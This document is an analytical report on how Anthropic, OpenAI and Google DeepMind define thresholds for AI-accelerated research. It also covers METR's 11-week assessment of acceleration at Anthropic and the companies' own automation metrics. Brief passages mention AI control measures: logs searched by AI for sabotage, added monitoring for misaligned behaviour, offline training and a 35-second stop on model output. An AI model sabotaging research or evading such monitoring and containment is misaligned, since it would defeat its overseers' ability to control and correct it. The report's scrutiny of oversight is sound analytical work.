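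The threshold requires that the trend should lead to further acceleration, so part of it is a forecast. Two people could agree on every past measurement and still disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed it. Cotra thinks it already has and says that the company told investors in November 2026 that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

### What Anthropic has to do after crossing it

Crossing the threshold doesn't by itself require Anthropic to stop. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model past the threshold, it must delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models can make that argument, it must at least match their precautions, and delay until it does.

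If instead a careless rival is two months behind, neither commitment to delay applies, because Anthropic doesn't have a secure lead and its competitors don't all have strong precautions. A delay would probably hurt the company most in this situation, and people outside it might also most want a promise here. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even in cases the commitments don't cover.

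Its other obligations mostly concern disclosure. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. If a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold, and the public version omits information readers need to judge the risk, at least one outside reviewer must assess a version with only legally necessary redactions. Anthropic asks the reviewer to publish comments within 30 days. If Anthropic determines that an internal model's research-related risks significantly exceed those it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

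Anthropic separately plans to log all critical AI development, use AI to search the logs for sabotage, and try unconventional security projects. It recommends that the whole industry go further, for instance by ensuring that developers can stop even their own chief executives from using such models to cause a catastrophe. It does not promise to meet these recommendations alone.

### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's levels

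OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for what it calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if it helps the company's research as much as a "highly performant" assistant for each researcher would, with the skills of a mid-career research engineer. The baseline is what the same researchers could do in 2024. Critical means fully automated AI research. A model reaches it either by being a research agent better than human scientists, or by producing a generation of model improvement (such as the step from o1 to o3, two of OpenAI's reasoning models) in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

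OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before release for a model that reaches the High capability threshold, and during development as well for one that reaches Critical. For self-improvement, OpenAI committed to halting further development at Critical until it had specified adequate safeguards. As written, this is stricter than Anthropic's policy. But OpenAI kept the option of adjusting its requirements if another company released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

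OpenAI may soon change these definitions. In August 2026, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the company was rewriting the framework, much of which dates to 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for its November models, still uses the High and Critical levels. It is unclear whether the rewrite will keep the 2025 wording.

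The September 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two levels for machine-learning research. AI reaches the automation level if it can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. It reaches the acceleration level if people have used it to make AI progress substantially faster than the historical rate. The framework gives no figure for "substantially", so two reviewers could disagree about whether a 50% speedup qualifies.

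| Company and level | What it measures | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lower level of 2025 | A worker replaced | One entry-level researcher |
| Anthropic, July 2026, substitution | Workers replaced | All research scientists and engineers |
| Anthropic, July 2026, acceleration | Rate of progress | Twice the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and twice the pace expected without AI |
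| OpenAI, High | An assistant supplied | A strong mid-career engineer for every researcher |
| OpenAI, Critical | A worker surpassed, or rate of progress | A superhuman research scientist, or five times the pace of 2024 |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Workers replaced | Any team working on AI |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Rate of progress | "Substantially" above historical rates |

The formulas used earlier for AI 2027's multipliers show roughly how far apart these levels are, again assuming that software supplies half of baseline progress and that labour and experiment compute matter equally. OpenAI's High level corresponds to a labour uplift of 2 if an assistant is worth as much as another researcher. Software progress is then 1.4 times as fast, and overall progress 1.2 times as fast. Anthropic's doubling of overall progress requires the labour uplift of 9 calculated earlier. The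 fivefold pace in OpenAI's Critical level requires software progress to be nine times as fast, and so a labour uplift of 81.

These figures depend heavily on the assumptions, but if they are right, OpenAI could reach High with progress only 20% faster, while Anthropic would still be far from its own threshold. A report that both companies had "crossed their AI research thresholds" could therefore describe very different amounts of acceleration.

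### OpenAI's poll of 28 researchers

OpenAI has asked its researchers whether they would prefer AI to an assistant almost identical to the one in its definition of High. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026), a Spanish-language press report, describes an internal poll published in November. Of 28 researchers, 27 said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer plus a model from 2024.

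The choice closely matches the definition, with the 2024 model as the baseline and the engineer as the assistant. A researcher who prefers the new model is therefore judging that it helps at least as much as the High threshold requires. The poll can't measure how much more it helps, but High sets only a minimum.

Still, the poll measures preference, while the High threshold concerns the model's effect on research. A researcher might prefer a model because it is available at midnight and doesn't need managing, even if an engineer would contribute more. The poll also compared the model with a mid-career engineer, whereas the definition specifies a "highly performant" one. Finally, the definition refers to every researcher, but the poll covered only 28 people. Even if OpenAI had picked them at random, the result would be consistent with anywhere from about 82% to nearly 100% of its researchers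 sharing the preference.

Another survey suggests a smaller benefit. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that researchers said they would trade a median of 40% of their team's headcount to keep their coding agents for three months. If six people with agents are worth ten without them, each person with agents is worth about 1.7 people without them. An assistant as useful as a colleague would raise that to 2. The two surveys don't necessarily conflict, because a team's headcount includes senior researchers, who may be harder to replace than a mid-career engineer. But near-unanimity in the poll can be consistent with a fairly modest uplift.

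OpenAI concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, meets the High threshold and that its sister model, GPT-6.2 Sol, doesn't. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) had reported that none of the three GPT-5.6 models met it. The poll doesn't directly confirm the company's finding about GPT-6.2 Astra, because it was about the newest internal model, which may not be Astra.

OpenAI's formal assessment used tests such as finding out why a research experiment failed and reducing the time needed to train a small language model. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, considers the tests good enough if OpenAI combines them with its staff's experience of using the model. That seems right, because a model could do well on set problems and still be a poor assistant. The poll is closer to the wording of the threshold, but enthusiasm for a new model could affect its results, whereas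 it can't raise a test score. Mowshowitz also notes that Astra and Sol are very close on OpenAI's internal version of the ECI, so a general capability index would have given little indication that only one of them had reached High.

OpenAI responded to the finding by increasing its monitoring for misaligned behaviour and strengthening its containment of models during training and testing. The Japanese press report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes safeguards that the company published the day after the system card. OpenAI trains its most advanced models without an internet connection and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to do so.

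OpenAI does not claim to have reached the Critical threshold. It concludes that people are still central to its research, and Infobae reports that OpenAI's researchers credited people with nearly all the main ideas behind its recent models. The pace of progress also shows no sign of a fivefold acceleration. A Russian press report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives OpenAI's rate since August 2025 as 16.4 points a year on its internal index. That is 17% higher than Epoch AI's estimate of 14 for the period since late 2024, although Epoch AI's figure is not the 2024 baseline that the definition uses.

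### Companies as judges of their own thresholds

Each company writes its own threshold, can revise it, and decides whether it has crossed it. Anthropic's threshold for AI research has had five versions in 21 months. The July 2026 version excluded the case in which AI only keeps progress from slowing, and about four months later the company told investors that it might soon meet the threshold. The revision may well describe Anthropic's original concern more accurately, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a change clarifies the threshold or weakens it when the company making the change would also bear the burden of crossing it.

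Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the company's directors, must also approve a Risk Report if the decision to proceed depends heavily on what competitors are doing. Outside review is compulsory only once the company concludes that a model crosses the threshold. If the company wrongly concluded that a model did not cross it, the review would not be automatic, though the trust has been able to request one since April 2026.

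Anthropic replies that it can't specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, because AI is changing too quickly. It shares unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, and staff can anonymously report violations of the policy. About once a year an outside firm checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right. Anthropic also says it would be best for third parties to oversee all the leading developers and decide whether their safety arguments are adequate.

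OpenAI wants the law to require AI companies to track and publish signs of recursive self-improvement. In September, OpenAI said it planned to keep reporting on its progress even without such a law, while protecting security and proprietary information. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate framework that explains how its safety practices fit the requirements of California and the European Union.

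These measures usefully make it easier for others to criticise a company's judgement, but under the policies the company still makes the decision. An outside reviewer can publicly disagree with Anthropic but cannot make it delay a model. Legal oversight of the kind both companies say they want could change that.

In the meantime, Anthropic could publish its figure for the fastest sustained pace of progress before AI contributed much, and commit to that figure before measuring again. Anyone forecasting when the company will cross its threshold should also name the version of the policy. They should specify whether the company's announcement or an outside assessment settles the question, because the announcement depends partly on what Anthropic is willing to admit.

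## METR's measurement of research acceleration at Anthropic

Anthropic decides for itself whether it has crossed its threshold, but has let METR check its reasoning. METR reviewed the section on automated research in two of Anthropic's Risk Reports. METR also measured how much faster Anthropic's models were improving, alongside the second review.

### From a staff survey to an 11-week assessment

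In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of its evidence was a survey of how staff used the model. In a review published in May, METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. Anthropic had asked too few people, given them too few answers to choose from and framed the questions badly. It had also counted one missing answer as a no, which matters more when the sample is small. METR's earlier research had shown that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

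METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. The reviewers still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that came out after the model's release, including METR's own tests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic's case relied substantially on evidence the public couldn't see, such as its internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

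Anthropic's next Risk Report, in August, concluded that AI had not yet doubled the pace of the company's progress. METR compared the public report with a private version and with other internal data. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In this review, METR thought Anthropic might already have crossed its early-warning threshold. That judgement covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July, and the company finished training at least two more before METR's work ended.

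METR's staff carried out the larger assessment from 12 August to 29 October and published it on 5 November, the same day as the review. The full version is about 100 pages long. Anthropic could redact any non-public information in it, but METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted information.

### Comparing two slopes

Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces METR's summary of what it saw. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute in many areas of research, and records of its past algorithmic efficiency. METR also saw headcounts, code counts, the company's spending on AI agents, and surveys of how much staff thought AI helped them. It interviewed about 15 key employees and worked closely with two who study acceleration at the company. In a few cases,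 Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

The main public result comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that the company's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The result of this kind of comparison depends on the break date. The comparison can also make a single jump look like a lasting change of pace, as an example with two hypothetical laboratories shows.

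| Date | Score of laboratory A | Score of laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 130 | 130 |
| April 2025 | 135 | 135 |
| October 2025 | 140 | 140 |
| April 2026 | 150 | 155 |
| October 2026 | 160 | 160 |

Both laboratories gained 10 points in the first year and 20 in the second, so this method gives an acceleration of 2 for each. But A is still gaining 20 points a year, while B made one large jump and then went back to gaining 10 a year. If both continue at these rates for another year, A's acceleration will still be 2 and B's will fall to 1.5. Even A's acceleration depends on the break date. It is about 1.7 with a break in April 2025 and 1.5 with one in April 2026.

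Mowshowitz says that Anthropic's public models alone could support a story like B's, with a jump at the Mythos model and otherwise no change of pace, but he thinks the newer internal models rule that story out. Those models also raised the estimate, from at least 1.5 in Anthropic's September report on Claude Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 in its safety report on a recent Haiku model. This rise might mean that progress is still speeding up. The estimate would also rise if the pace had changed only once, because each new model adds to the evidence from the faster period.

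The result also depends on the baseline, which is described differently across sources. In its overall conclusion, METR compares the present pace with that of March 2024 to October 2025. In a passage quoted by NDTV, METR equates the past year's progress with that of the two years from October 2023. Cotra describes the comparison as being with the previous 12 months. These baselines would give the same answer if progress had been steady, but METR gives reasons why Anthropic's early growth might have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive than it was.

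METR's conclusion about capabilities is less precise than its estimate from the index. It thinks Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty the statistical method can capture. The French technology writer Eric Thomas notes in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles* that the estimate varies more widely than this interval with the choice of method. METR's wider range also has to allow for the possibility that the index doesn't measure the right thing.

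### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Growth at the same yearly rate as before contributes to progress but doesn't make it accelerate.

The size of the effect also makes training compute a poor explanation. Suppose training compute supplied half of Anthropic's earlier progress and grew fourfold a year, or two doublings. If software progress continued at its earlier rate, training compute would have to double 5.6 times a year, growing almost 50-fold, to make overall progress 1.9 times as fast. A reviewer with the company's records would probably notice that much growth.

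Compute for experiments is harder to rule out as a cause, since METR's finding about training compute doesn't exclude it. Tadepalli argues that the compute Anthropic uses for research and development explains much of its acceleration. In the Cobb-Douglas formula used earlier, with labour and compute equally important, a laboratory with four times as much experiment compute makes software progress twice as fast, and overall progress 1.5 times as fast, even if AI gives no help.

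METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, with significant uncertainty. It thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that AI's contribution had grown over time.

The size of AI's effect depends on how large a majority of the increase it accounts for. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast, just over half of the increase would mean that AI alone raised the pace to about 1.45 times its earlier rate, and 80% would mean about 1.7 times. The AI Futures Project took the 1.7 figure from the report when it changed its forecasts. If progress is actually only 1.3 times as fast, just over half of the increase would mean that AI raised the pace by about 15%.

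METR used interviews and staff surveys to check this conclusion. The Indian Express reports that employees with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The figures came from interviews and informal Slack polls, so they are open to some of the objections METR had made to the survey in May.

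There are good reasons to distrust such answers. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers an earlier claim that AI had made Anthropic's staff four times as productive, and concludes that a true labour uplift of 4 is very unlikely. In METR's survey of people who use AI tools, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

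Another estimate uses the eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output. Kwa, writing for METR, calculates from this rise that coding agents alone must have more than doubled what a researcher gets done, if a line of code is as valuable as before.

The table shows the results of applying the formulas from the AI 2027 discussion to these numbers, again assuming that software supplied half of baseline progress and that labour and experiment compute matter equally.

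| Labour uplift | Where the figure comes from | Software progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Kwa's lower limit | 1.4 times as fast | 1.2 times as fast |
| 4 | Anthropic staff, earlier model | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 6 | Anthropic staff, Mythos 5 | 2.4 times | 1.7 times |
| 12 | Anthropic staff, newest internal model | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |

Halving the staff's latest figure only lowers overall progress from 2.2 to 1.7 times the old pace. So METR can reasonably say that the self-reports are consistent with a doubling, but they would also have been consistent with a much smaller acceleration. Any uplift between 4 and 21 would give an overall acceleration within METR's confidence interval. Because the surveys can't narrow the answer much, the argument depends mainly on the index.

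Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mostly by assisting people, and less through fully autonomous work. Anthropic could therefore have a large labour uplift with a small automation share. METR saw some signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

### Why the public trend looks steadier

Epoch AI's index of public models has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, and that pace did not double in October 2025. Epoch AI reported an acceleration in April, but it came from reasoning models, which first appeared in 2024, so it mostly falls within METR's baseline period.

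The public index leaves out the models that matter most to METR's result. Anthropic told METR about three recent internal models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, that it hadn't released. It finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. Because the index covers only public models, it may detect an acceleration months late, or miss part of it if a company never releases its best models.

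Including internal models also creates a problem, because they have no release date. Suppose a company releases one model in October 2025 and finishes training another in October 2026 that scores 20 points higher. The company seems to have gained 20 points in a year. But if it would have needed until January 2027 to release the second model, the gain from release to release is only 16 points a year. Anyone repeating METR's comparison should therefore use the same kind of date for every model.

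Epoch AI's trend also follows the best model from any company, whereas METR studied one company. A company that is catching up with its rivals can speed up even if the frontier keeps advancing at the same rate. For example, if the frontier rises by 14 points in a year, a company that starts six points behind and catches up gains 20.

The combined revenue of AI companies can accelerate even when no individual company's revenue does. Benjamin Todd finds in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. The total sped up because Anthropic, the faster-growing company, became a larger part of it. The faster revenue growth therefore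 provides little independent support for METR's finding.

The two indices may also measure somewhat different abilities. Todd guesses that Anthropic's version, the AECI, contains more coding and agent tasks and less mathematics. If AI has recently improved faster at coding than at mathematics, the AECI would show more acceleration than the other index, even for the same models.

Individual scores are uncertain too. Epoch AI scores the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at about 134, with a range from 130 to 139. That range is wider than half a year's progress at 14 points a year. An error of this size in one model's score can greatly change the slope over a few months, though it hardly affects a trend over several years.

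On Anthropic's index, Mythos seemed to represent six months of progress in 2.2 months, 2.7 times the usual pace, but outside analysts reportedly found it on trend. A reader then pointed out to Todd that both claims relied on the same AECI scores from Anthropic. The outside analysis therefore did not independently check the company's data, and the different conclusions must have come from how people drew the trend.

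### Evidence that outsiders can't check

METR's conclusion covers tasks with clear instructions and verifiable results. Developers can train a model on such tasks by rewarding correct answers, so it may improve at them faster than at deciding which research questions are worth asking. METR is less sure how far the acceleration extends to broader and vaguer work. The measurement could also understate the acceleration, since METR found that the AECI had sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

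Most of the METR staff who worked on the project now think Anthropic's pace has about doubled, but the team still has disagreements. METR had thought a clear acceleration would be surprising, because ideas become harder to find and progress depends on growing compute. It is somewhat reassuring that reviewers who started with this view changed their minds after seeing the data.

The public version includes the AECI estimate, so readers can at least question the baseline and the break date. But Cotra notes that METR's reasons for attributing most of the continuing acceleration to AI are redacted. That attribution is the part of the result that matters most for recursive self-improvement. METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal.

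ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces the response of Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argues that publishing exactly what is driving the speedup would hurt the company commercially and show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about.

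This is a reasonable argument for keeping research methods from competitors, but a weaker one for keeping them from governments. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to see the full report and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic. A second evaluator bound by a confidentiality agreement could also check METR's reasoning without publishing the methods.

METR was substantially, but not completely, independent of Anthropic. NDTV reports that METR accepts no payment from AI companies, though they give it free access to models. McCandlish says METR was completely free to form its own conclusions. But it depended on Anthropic's staff to collect and explain data, and two of them also gave feedback on the analysis. An outside team could hardly have understood so much private research in 11 weeks without that help.

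METR's finding about future bottlenecks is especially uncertain. METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, data, training compute or experiment compute would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. However, its view changed several times as it learned more, and it wasn't confident in its latest assessment. Most of the researchers Forethought interviewed earlier had said the main limit on acceleration was the time experiments take. Anthropic redacted the detailed analysis, so outsiders can't tell whether METR found a good answer to that concern.

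If there is no such limit, METR sees a significant risk that better models will make progress faster still. Cotra says that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, implies superintelligence within a year. Comparing two slopes can't establish that the acceleration compounds, because the result would be much the same whether the pace of progress had doubled once and then held steady or was rising continuously. METR did see evidence that some growth rates had recently risen further, so compounding is a serious possibility, but it needs support from data on several successive periods.

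### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. She works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. METR's report seems to her to show both the pace the threshold requires and a plausible link to AI. She calls it the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years.

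Her case is strong on the link to AI, since METR thinks it likely that AI is responsible for most of the acceleration.

It is less clear whether the pace of progress has reached the required factor of 2. METR's central estimate from the index is slightly below 2, and it compares the present pace with an average, whereas Anthropic's policy uses the fastest sustained period. Suppose the index rose by 15 points a year on average before October 2025, but by 18 a year during the best three generations of models. A present pace of 28.5 points a year would then be 1.9 times the average but only 1.6 times the best period. However, the policy also counts acceleration that Anthropic expects, so the company could already meet this part of the definition if it expects to pass a factor of 2 soon.

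Anthropic's full definition also requires the present pace to be twice what it would expect today without much help from AI. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI supplied 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be about 1.2 times the old pace. The present pace would be about 1.6 times that, so Anthropic would not meet the requirement.

The answer could change if, as Cotra argues, the acceleration has used up the easy ideas sooner, because progress without AI might then fall below the old pace. At 0.9 times the old pace, for instance, the ratio would be 2.1 and Anthropic would pass. METR's statement that AI caused most of the acceleration isn't enough to determine which of these calculations is right, because it doesn't include the pace that Anthropic's researchers could manage today without AI.

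The policy's threshold also depends on whether the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. METR claimed only a "significant risk" of this, which is weaker than saying it is likely. A reader of METR's report could therefore conclude either that Anthropic had probably crossed the threshold or that it was close but had not yet crossed it. Cotra's reading is plausible, but the public evidence doesn't rule out the other one.

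In the prospectus for its stock-market listing, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A prospectus warns investors about possible risks, so this wording commits the company to less than a formal finding under its safety policy would. The statement still shows that Anthropic considered the possibility serious enough to disclose.

McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He also pointed to METR's finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. He promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy. To answer Cotra, that analysis would need to include the rate Anthropic uses for its fastest earlier period and its estimate of today's pace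 without AI.

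## The developers' own counts of research done by AI

Few outsiders get the access that METR had at Anthropic, so most public information about AI's role in AI research comes from the companies' own figures. OpenAI has also set targets of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

### An intern in 2026 and a researcher in 2028

OpenAI defines the intern as a system that works "under human direction" on clearly specified research, including some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI said on 6 September 2026 that it had reached this target by its own measurements.

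The definition gives no success rate, so a system that finishes one three-day task in ten could arguably meet it. "Human direction" is also vague, since it could mean one set of instructions at the start or a correction every hour. In the six months before the announcement, people stepped in at least once during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. That is compatible with the definition, but the definition covers tasks that take a few days, and agents needed more help as tasks got more complex.

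To confirm the claim, a neutral judge would need a sample of multi-day tasks chosen before anyone knew how the agents did on them, a minimum success rate, and a limit on human help. Giving the same tasks to human interns would also be useful. Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, told The Information that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human research intern for most tasks. He is well placed to know, but he works for OpenAI and was stating a preference rather than reporting a test.

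OpenAI says the automated researcher will work under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend). *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes it as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. Judging whether a system asks good questions is hard because the answer may take months to emerge. One test would be to mix AI proposals with human ones, have researchers choose the best without knowing who wrote them, and check a year later which had improved OpenAI's models. The trial would have to start by about March 2027 to produce a result by March 2028. OpenAI could meet its target and still be far from Cotra's full automation, because the target keeps human supervisors.

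### How OpenAI counts a success

For its September report, OpenAI used an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that examines researchers' sessions with coding agents and judges whether each task succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long it estimated a person would have needed, and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. In November OpenAI published these success rates for agents working without help.

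| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

If the November figures also leave out uncertain outcomes, they may be too high. It is easier to tell whether a program runs than whether someone has correctly explained a strange experimental result. Suppose 60 of 100 tasks have a clear outcome, and agents complete 46% of those but only 20% of the other 40. Their success rate on all 100 would be about 36%.

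Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. The Russian press report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* also gives success rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments used to train and test models. For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

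Because of these differences, the overall success rate can rise even if the agents don't improve. Suppose researchers first give agents 50 monitoring tasks and 50 tasks writing code to run finished models, and the agents succeed at 79% of the monitoring tasks and 25% of the coding tasks. The overall rate is 52%. If the researchers then learn what agents are good at and switch to 80 monitoring tasks and 20 coding tasks, the rate rises to 68%. According to Infobae, OpenAI warned that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the improvement.

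Researchers may also give agents harder tasks as they come to trust them more, which can hide an improvement. OpenAI could reduce this distortion by calculating a rate for each kind of task and averaging the rates with the same weights every month. A better check would be to save a sample of the March tasks, with the files available to the agents, and run October's agents on those tasks.

The 46% covers only tasks that people chose to give to agents, so it doesn't measure what share of all tasks is automated. If researchers give agents a fifth of their two-to-four-hour tasks, and agents complete 46% of those, agents do only about 9% of all such tasks alone.

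### Who had the ideas

High-level planning made up a very small share of what OpenAI's agents produced between January and August. To learn how much AI contributed to the thinking, OpenAI asked its researchers where the key ideas behind two recent models had come from.

Researchers working on pretraining (the stage in which a model learns to predict text) credited people with every central idea for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said the main idea was his own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. The researchers working on post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models.

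The change between the two models is some evidence that AI has begun to contribute ideas, though this evidence comes from a few people's recollections. "AI has the key ideas" would make a poor target without a rule for sharing credit, because someone could count the idea that needed Codex's change as human, joint or neither. One researcher believed he was still better than AI at judging which ideas deserved attention, but had no confidence that this would last.

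OpenAI asked 101 research staff how much headcount or computing power they would trade for three months of coding agents. The median answers were 40% of headcount and 30% of computing power. The Cobb-Douglas formula gives a rough estimate of the speedup these answers imply. If staff thought they would break even on either trade, the two answers agree when the exponents are about 0.41 for labour and 0.59 for computing power, because 0.6^0.41 and 0.7^0.59 are both about 0.81. A team without agents would then make about 81% as much progress as it would with them, so the agents make its software progress about 1.2 times as fast.

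That is a much smaller gain than the reports from Anthropic's staff suggest. The estimate may be too low, because some people may have been reluctant to trade away colleagues even in a hypothetical question. The formula also assumes that a team can adjust to losing people or compute, which may be hard within three months.

### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three things for AI companies to measure: how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. For the first, Anthropic created a prototype called the R&D Automation Index, using Epoch AI's scale from AL0 to AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the main levels:

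- **AL0:** AI is not involved.
- **AL3, "collaborates":** AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction.
- **AL4, "leads":** AI can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
- **AL5:** AI can find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution without people.

Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research work in February 2026 and 26% in August. In August, more than 90% of the work, including the 26% that Claude led, was at AL3 or above. Anthropic found no area of work at AL5. People still supervise the work that Claude leads, so the 26% is not the automation share.

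A threshold like this can make a small improvement look large. If "most of a task" means more than half, AI that goes from doing 45% of many tasks to doing 55% could move all of them into the "leads" category, though its share of the work on those tasks would have risen by only ten percentage points.

The share can also rise without AI taking over any work that people used to do. Suppose people lead 99 of a laboratory's 100 tasks and AI leads one. If cheap AI labour makes 34 extra tasks worth doing, and AI leads all of them, AI's share rises to 35 of 134 tasks, or 26%, while people still lead the same 99. The extra work might be valuable, but the index alone doesn't measure its value.

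Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other work records, which its own models rated. A message that says Claude fixed a bug may not show how often its author had to intervene, and a Claude model may rate Claude's work too generously. If Anthropic used a newer model for the August ratings, the change of model could explain some of the rise. Anthropic could test this by having one model rate both months, and by having people rate a sample without seeing the model's ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. Anthropic also plans to let independent evaluators inside the company monitor such measurements.

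### Why activity is not progress

OpenAI's use of agents has grown much faster than any measure of its progress.

| Agent use per day, at list prices | Mid-August 2026 | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median researcher | Over $600 | $1,500 | $2,400 |
| Researcher at the 90th percentile | Over $7,000 | $11,000 | $23,000 |

These are the prices an outside customer would pay, not OpenAI's own costs. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* finds the same pace in Epoch AI's analysis. If research progress rose in proportion to agent use, OpenAI's progress would have sped up about fourfold between August and October. But OpenAI's internal capability index has risen only 17% faster since August 2025 than Epoch AI's estimate of the wider trend. Even that difference may be misleading, because OpenAI says its models score higher on its own version of the index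 than on the original.

Running time is a similarly poor guide. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, which eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains as 24.8 hours of agent running time per eight-hour human day, including agents that other agents started. An agent that spends all night on a failed experiment adds as much to the total as one that spends all night making a discovery. Anthropic's count of about 30,000 agents working at any one time has the same weakness.

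The number of experiments is a closer measure of research, but it isn't enough either. In August, OpenAI's active experimenters each ran more experiments than at any time since the company began tracking this in January 2025. OpenAI's compute had also grown a lot, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from agents. The company expects its researchers to spend more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and says compute may also become a tighter limit.

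Total activity can also stay steady while the most important work slows down. In August, after OpenAI restricted work on Astra for security reasons, the number of chips assigned to training experiments with Astra-class models, its most capable, fell by 59% in a week. Researchers moved other models onto the freed chips, which made up for about 85% of the drop, so the total changed little.

Some of OpenAI's evidence does suggest that AI saves researchers time. Researchers now ask for less help on a main technical support channel. Attendance fell at several teams' help sessions, and one team ended its sessions to work on other improvements. TechRadar reports that researchers can build experimental tools in a day instead of several, though work that agents seem to have finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

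### What eight times as much code implies

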